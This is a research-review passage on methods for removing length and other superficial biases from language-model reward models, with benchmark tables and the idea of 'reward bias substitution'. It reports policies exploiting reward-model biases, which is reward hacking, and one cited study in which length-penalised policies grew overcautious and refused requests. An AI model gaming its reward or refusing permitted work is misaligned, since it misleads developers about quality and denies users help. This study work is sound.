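In the running example, the short correct answer scores 1.2 and the long wrong one 1.7. Suppose answers as short as the first average 0.9, and answers as long as the second average 1.6. Subtracting these averages gives corrected scores of 0.3 and 0.1, so the correct answer now scores higher.

Few answers have exactly the same length, so the researchers fit a smooth curve through the scores, giving nearby lengths more weight and outliers less. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

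The method assumes that long answers are, on average, no better than short ones. If the answer scoring 1.7 was a full explanation and the one scoring 1.2 left out half the steps, the same subtraction would reverse a correct ranking. Huang and colleagues include a constant that lets developers subtract only part of the estimated bonus, but to choose its value, developers need to know how much of the bonus is bias.

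The researchers tested 33 reward models on RewardBench. On average, the correction alone raised accuracy by 2.93 points, a fixed length penalty alone by a little over 2, and the two combined by 3.11. A few models got worse, but by no more than about a point. The researchers estimated the correction's curve from the benchmark's own answers, though without using the labels, so it may have fit the test better than a curve estimated from other data would.

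They also used the corrected scores to choose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained policies on these pairs with DPO. The table shows the results for one reward model, FsfairX. The length-controlled win rate is how often GPT-4 picks the policy's answer over a fixed competitor's, adjusted statistically for length.

| Policy | Scores used | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length (characters) | Average on eight other benchmarks |
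|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Before training | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| | Original | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| | Fixed length penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| | Corrected | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Before training | 47.0% | 1,521 | 63.7 |
| | Original | 62.8% | 2,365 | 58.9 |
| | Fixed length penalty | 67.5% | 1,491 | 60.5 |
| | Corrected | 69.5% | 1,798 | 60.8 |

The corrected scores gave the best results in both cases, but the fixed penalty achieved most of the gain. Training also lowered the policies' results on the other benchmarks, which include maths and general knowledge, but both corrections reduced this loss. This reduction is useful evidence because most of these benchmarks check for correct answers, whereas the adjusted win rate is designed to discount length.

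### When the average misleads

The same correction worked less well in a later test with newer reward models. Lamparth and colleagues had a small language model write 64 answers to each prompt, and the reward models picked the best. On chat prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers, but the correlation among answers to the same prompt rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

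The pooled curve also reflects differences between prompts, which probably explains the result. Suppose requests for essays get long answers with high scores, and simple questions get short answers with lower scores. The curve will rise with length even if length has no effect on scores within any one prompt, and subtracting it will penalise the longer answers to every prompt. The reverse can happen in maths, where hard problems may produce long attempts with low scores. The curve then falls with length, and subtracting it rewards longer answers.

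The results fit this explanation. After the correction, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers on chat prompts, while all five models favoured longer ones on maths problems. The average rate at which the models chose the correct maths answer fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, and the rate for the Allen Institute's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Three of the researchers who ran this test had also developed a competing method, described below, although they used the original correction's default settings. Huang and colleagues' DPO experiment also compared answers to the same prompt, and there the correction helped considerably. Both reward models in that experiment dated from 2024 and were among the eight of ten leading models in which the same study had found severe length bias. In the newer models, length had little effect among answers to the same prompt even before correction, so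 a rough correction had less to fix and could easily add its own bias.

### Removing a direction inside the network

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal activity instead of its final score. Just before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers collect hidden states for padded and concise correct answers to the same maths problems. Subtracting the concise average from the padded average gives a direction, p, along which the two groups differ. After scaling p to length 1, they remove this component from every hidden state h:

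corrected h = h − (p · h) p

Suppose a hidden state contains just two numbers, 3 and 2, and the first encodes length. If the last layer computes the score as half the first number plus the second, the score is 3.5. Removing the length direction sets the first number to 0, which lowers the score to 2. Real hidden states have far more numbers, and the length direction usually combines many of them.

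The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct maths answer above a wrong one of ordinary length, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer: before | After | Padded correct answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
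| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The correction shrank the gap between concise and padded answers from 25 points to about 6 for the Allen Institute's model, but barely changed the Llama-based Skywork model. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded answers fell by 37 points, but this also counts as a success, because the correction removed the preference for length that had hidden the model's inability to judge the maths.

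These tests used the same kind of padded maths answers as the correction itself. On RewardBench 2, which covers many other tasks, the correction cut DeBERTa's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. The correlation for the Allen Institute's model rose from 0.37 to 0.44, because the correction removed its penalty on padding.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the Allen Institute's model lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues treated a loss of less than 5 points as acceptable. That limit is generous, since they report that only about 5 points separated the five best models on the leaderboard.

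For chat prompts, the researchers estimated a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt. For four of the five reward models, the answers chosen after correction were better than those chosen before it, with length-controlled win rates of 51% to 54%. The exception was again the Allen Institute's model, at 46%. It already slightly favoured shorter chat answers, so there was little length bias to remove.

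The method also worked for hedging, where it cut the average loss of accuracy on hedged correct answers from 22.6 points to about zero. But it failed for sycophancy, apparently because a single direction can't separate agreement with correct suggestions from agreement with incorrect ones. On multiple-choice maths, the Allen Institute's model agreed with users' incorrect suggestions more often after the correction (89% against 76%), and with correct ones much less often (28% against 96%).

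### Retraining on paraphrases or reweighted pairs

The methods so far require developers to name the feature they want to remove. Wu and colleagues, who created reWordBench, instead trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + α × (score of answer − score of paraphrase)²

On the hard chat pairs, reWordBench's edits lowered the standard model's accuracy by 16.6 points and the retrained model's by only 8.7. However, the retrained model was also less accurate on the original pairs, so it had less accuracy to lose. The penalty may explain part of this lower accuracy, because a model can minimise it by giving every answer the same score. A large α, the constant that sets the penalty's weight, therefore discourages some of the score differences that the model needs to rank answers.

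Patterning changes how much weight each preference pair gets in training. Lamparth and colleagues report that Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how each Skywork pair affected a reward model's performance on different parts of RM-Bench, then retrained the model with more weight on helpful pairs and less on harmful ones. Because the researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the results, a gain there is weak evidence of improvement elsewhere.

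Patterning also reduced accuracy on Easy pairs by 44 points in one group of safety prompts, where the better answer responds to the user instead of refusing. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced this to training pairs in which the preferred answer was long and helpful and the rejected one was a short refusal. Patterning had given these pairs less weight because they encourage a preference for length, but they also teach a reward model not to favour refusing harmless requests.

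### Which of these methods could correct for capitals?

None of these experiments tried to remove a capitalisation bias directly. The RM-Bench pairs used to test patterning and BIASREDUCER vary length and Markdown, but not case. REFORM, which retrains a reward model on its own mistakes, gave unclear results for capitals.

Huang and colleagues' method can handle any feature that software can count. When they used it on Markdown headings, lists and bold type, accuracy on RewardBench rose by an average of 1.86 points. A developer could also apply it to capital letters. But the method needs many answers at every level of the feature, and answers written entirely in capitals are probably rare. The estimated bonus or penalty for capitals would then depend on a few unusual answers, some of which might deserve low scores for other reasons.

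Removing a direction from the hidden state looks more promising for capitalisation than for length, because two versions of an answer can differ only in their capitals, while a padded answer also differs from a concise one in its wording. Removing one direction might not be enough, since a few capitalised words could affect the network differently from a whole answer in capitals.

A developer could also convert every answer to lower case before scoring it. Capitalisation would then have no effect on the score, but the conversion would remove the difference between "US" and "us" and give the reward model text unlike most of its training data. A policy trained on these scores would not be rewarded for using capitals correctly.

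### Questions that need long answers

A uniform length correction treats a request for an essay the same way as a request for a date. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested two existing methods, ODIN's separate length score and balancing the data so that longer answers win half the time. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, both methods weakened the link between length and score, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

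Bu and colleagues' alternative keeps the length score but adjusts its weight to the prompt:

score = quality score + w(prompt) × length score

The reward model learns w during training. Ideally, w would be close to zero for a question about a capital city and larger for a request to explain a theory. The table compares policies trained with PPO using each of the corrected reward models. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of a policy trained using an ordinary reward model. That policy's answers averaged 261 tokens.

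| Correction | Mean length (tokens) | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| Separate length score (ODIN) | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Weight adjusted to the prompt | 228 | 37% | 28% |

Balancing the data shortened answers far below the starting model's average of 198 tokens, and the judge clearly disfavoured them. Of the three corrections, only the adjusted weight beat the ordinary reward model. The corrections that gave longer answers did better, as we would also expect if the judge were biased towards length. Such a bias can't explain the adjusted policy's lead over the ordinary policy, though, because the ordinary policy's answers were longer. Each result comes from a single run.

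ODIN did worse in Bu and colleagues' experiments than in the original study. The original study compared policies at matched lengths, while Bu and colleagues compared them after the same number of training steps, and the two studies used different preference data. Kim and colleagues also found that an ODIN policy did worse than an uncorrected one, but the ODIN policy did worse than the starting model too. Lamparth and colleagues point out that their reconstruction of the method may have failed.

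The reward model learns the prompt-dependent weight w from the same human choices that created the length bias. If annotators preferred padded answers to certain kinds of question, w could bring the bias back for those questions.

### How one correction can strengthen another bias

Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one bias can make a policy exploit another, which they call reward bias substitution. Suppose a reward model scores answers as

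score = quality + 0.5 × length + 0.5 × confident wording

with each feature measured in standard deviations. In the starting model's answers, let length and confident wording have a correlation of −0.5, because hedges make answers longer. Quality is unrelated to either, and all three follow bell curves.

With β at 0.5, the best policy under the KL penalty raises both length and confident wording by 0.5 standard deviations. The two biases partly cancel because rewarding length encourages hedges, while rewarding confidence discourages them. Removing length from the score, while leaving the reward for confidence unchanged, lowers length to 0.5 standard deviations below its starting value but doubles the increase in confident wording to 1 standard deviation.

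If length and confidence had been uncorrelated in the starting model's answers, confidence would have risen by 1 standard deviation both with and without the correction. The side effect therefore depends on the starting model as well as the reward model, and a benchmark that scores a fixed set of answers can't reveal it.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models to train against the same corrected reward model. The correction improves the first model's answers. It also improves the second model's answers, but changes another superficial feature. In the third, another feature changes without any gain in quality, and in the fourth, quality falls while the other features stay the same. The benchmark results are identical in all four cases, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer.

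A second theorem shows that researchers can tell these outcomes apart by measuring the trained policies' own answers. They have to compare policies trained with and without the correction, checking answer quality and every superficial feature of interest. The first theorem shows that a good benchmark score can accompany a bad outcome, but not how often this happens. Its four starting models are mathematical constructions rather than real language models.

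### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To look for the effect in practice, Lamparth and colleagues extended the GRPO runs with a small Llama model described earlier by subtracting a length penalty from the score:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They trained four policies at each of three values of λ, and the table gives the averages. Confidence is the probability the policy assigned to its own TriviaQA answers being correct. The last row shows how often a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, where 50% would mean confidence carried no information.

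| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Factual accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answer has higher confidence | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Factual accuracy fell by 15 points with the strongest penalty, while the policies became slightly more confident. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't fall, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the damage. Training without a penalty left factual accuracy unchanged, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

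It is less clear that the bias moved from length to confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, so most of the overconfidence came from the loss of accuracy. The explanation also assumes that the reward model scores confident wording higher. Fein and colleagues' tests on hedging support this, but the experiment did not measure whether policies trained with the penalty relied more on such wording, or whether they refused or abstained more often. The strong penalty may have damaged the answers directly.

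The size of the penalty also matters. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by an average of only 12 tokens, partly because answers were limited to 256 tokens. The middle penalty brought the average length back close to its starting value, with a fall in accuracy small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy clearly fell only when the penalty made answers shorter than they had been before training. Even then, the accuracy estimate from the four runs was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

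Other experiments have also found that discouraging one fault can lead to another. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues in which policies trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, because they became too cautious and refused requests. That evidence is qualitative, and the study didn't compare the refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty. The word alignment score used in translation is a clearer example, since it discouraged added content but rewarded copying from the source.

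### How convincing are the reported successes?

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and concluded that none had shown that a bias could be removed without side effects. Five showed lower quality in at least one setting, including Huang and colleagues' correction and Fein and colleagues' method, which are both in this group because of the new tests with 64 answers per prompt. Another twelve reported better policies or better choices among answers, but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen gave no usable measure of how the correction affected the answers a policy writes or a reward model selects.

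Missing measurements are not evidence that a correction failed, and some of the reported gains are large. Kim and colleagues trained a reward model on extra pairs designed to separate length from content. The resulting policy gave shorter answers, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 19% to 37%. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to the relation between length and score and trained the reward model not to follow it, which raised the win rate and shortened answers in all seven set-ups they tested. A shift to another bias could have offset only part of these gains, unless the judge shared that bias.

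That exception matters because most of these studies use a language model to judge the answers, and a judge biased towards confident wording could score a rise in confidence as an improvement. In the penalty experiment, accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions but not on multiple-choice ones, which shows why several measures are needed.

Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing a corrected reward model with best-of-n sampling or a short training run, using at least two different starting models. They also recommend checking the accuracy of the resulting answers and tracking changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. This takes more resources than running a benchmark, and it can detect only the side effects that developers choose to measure. The recommended measures don't include capitalisation, so a developer worried about it would have to count capitals separately.
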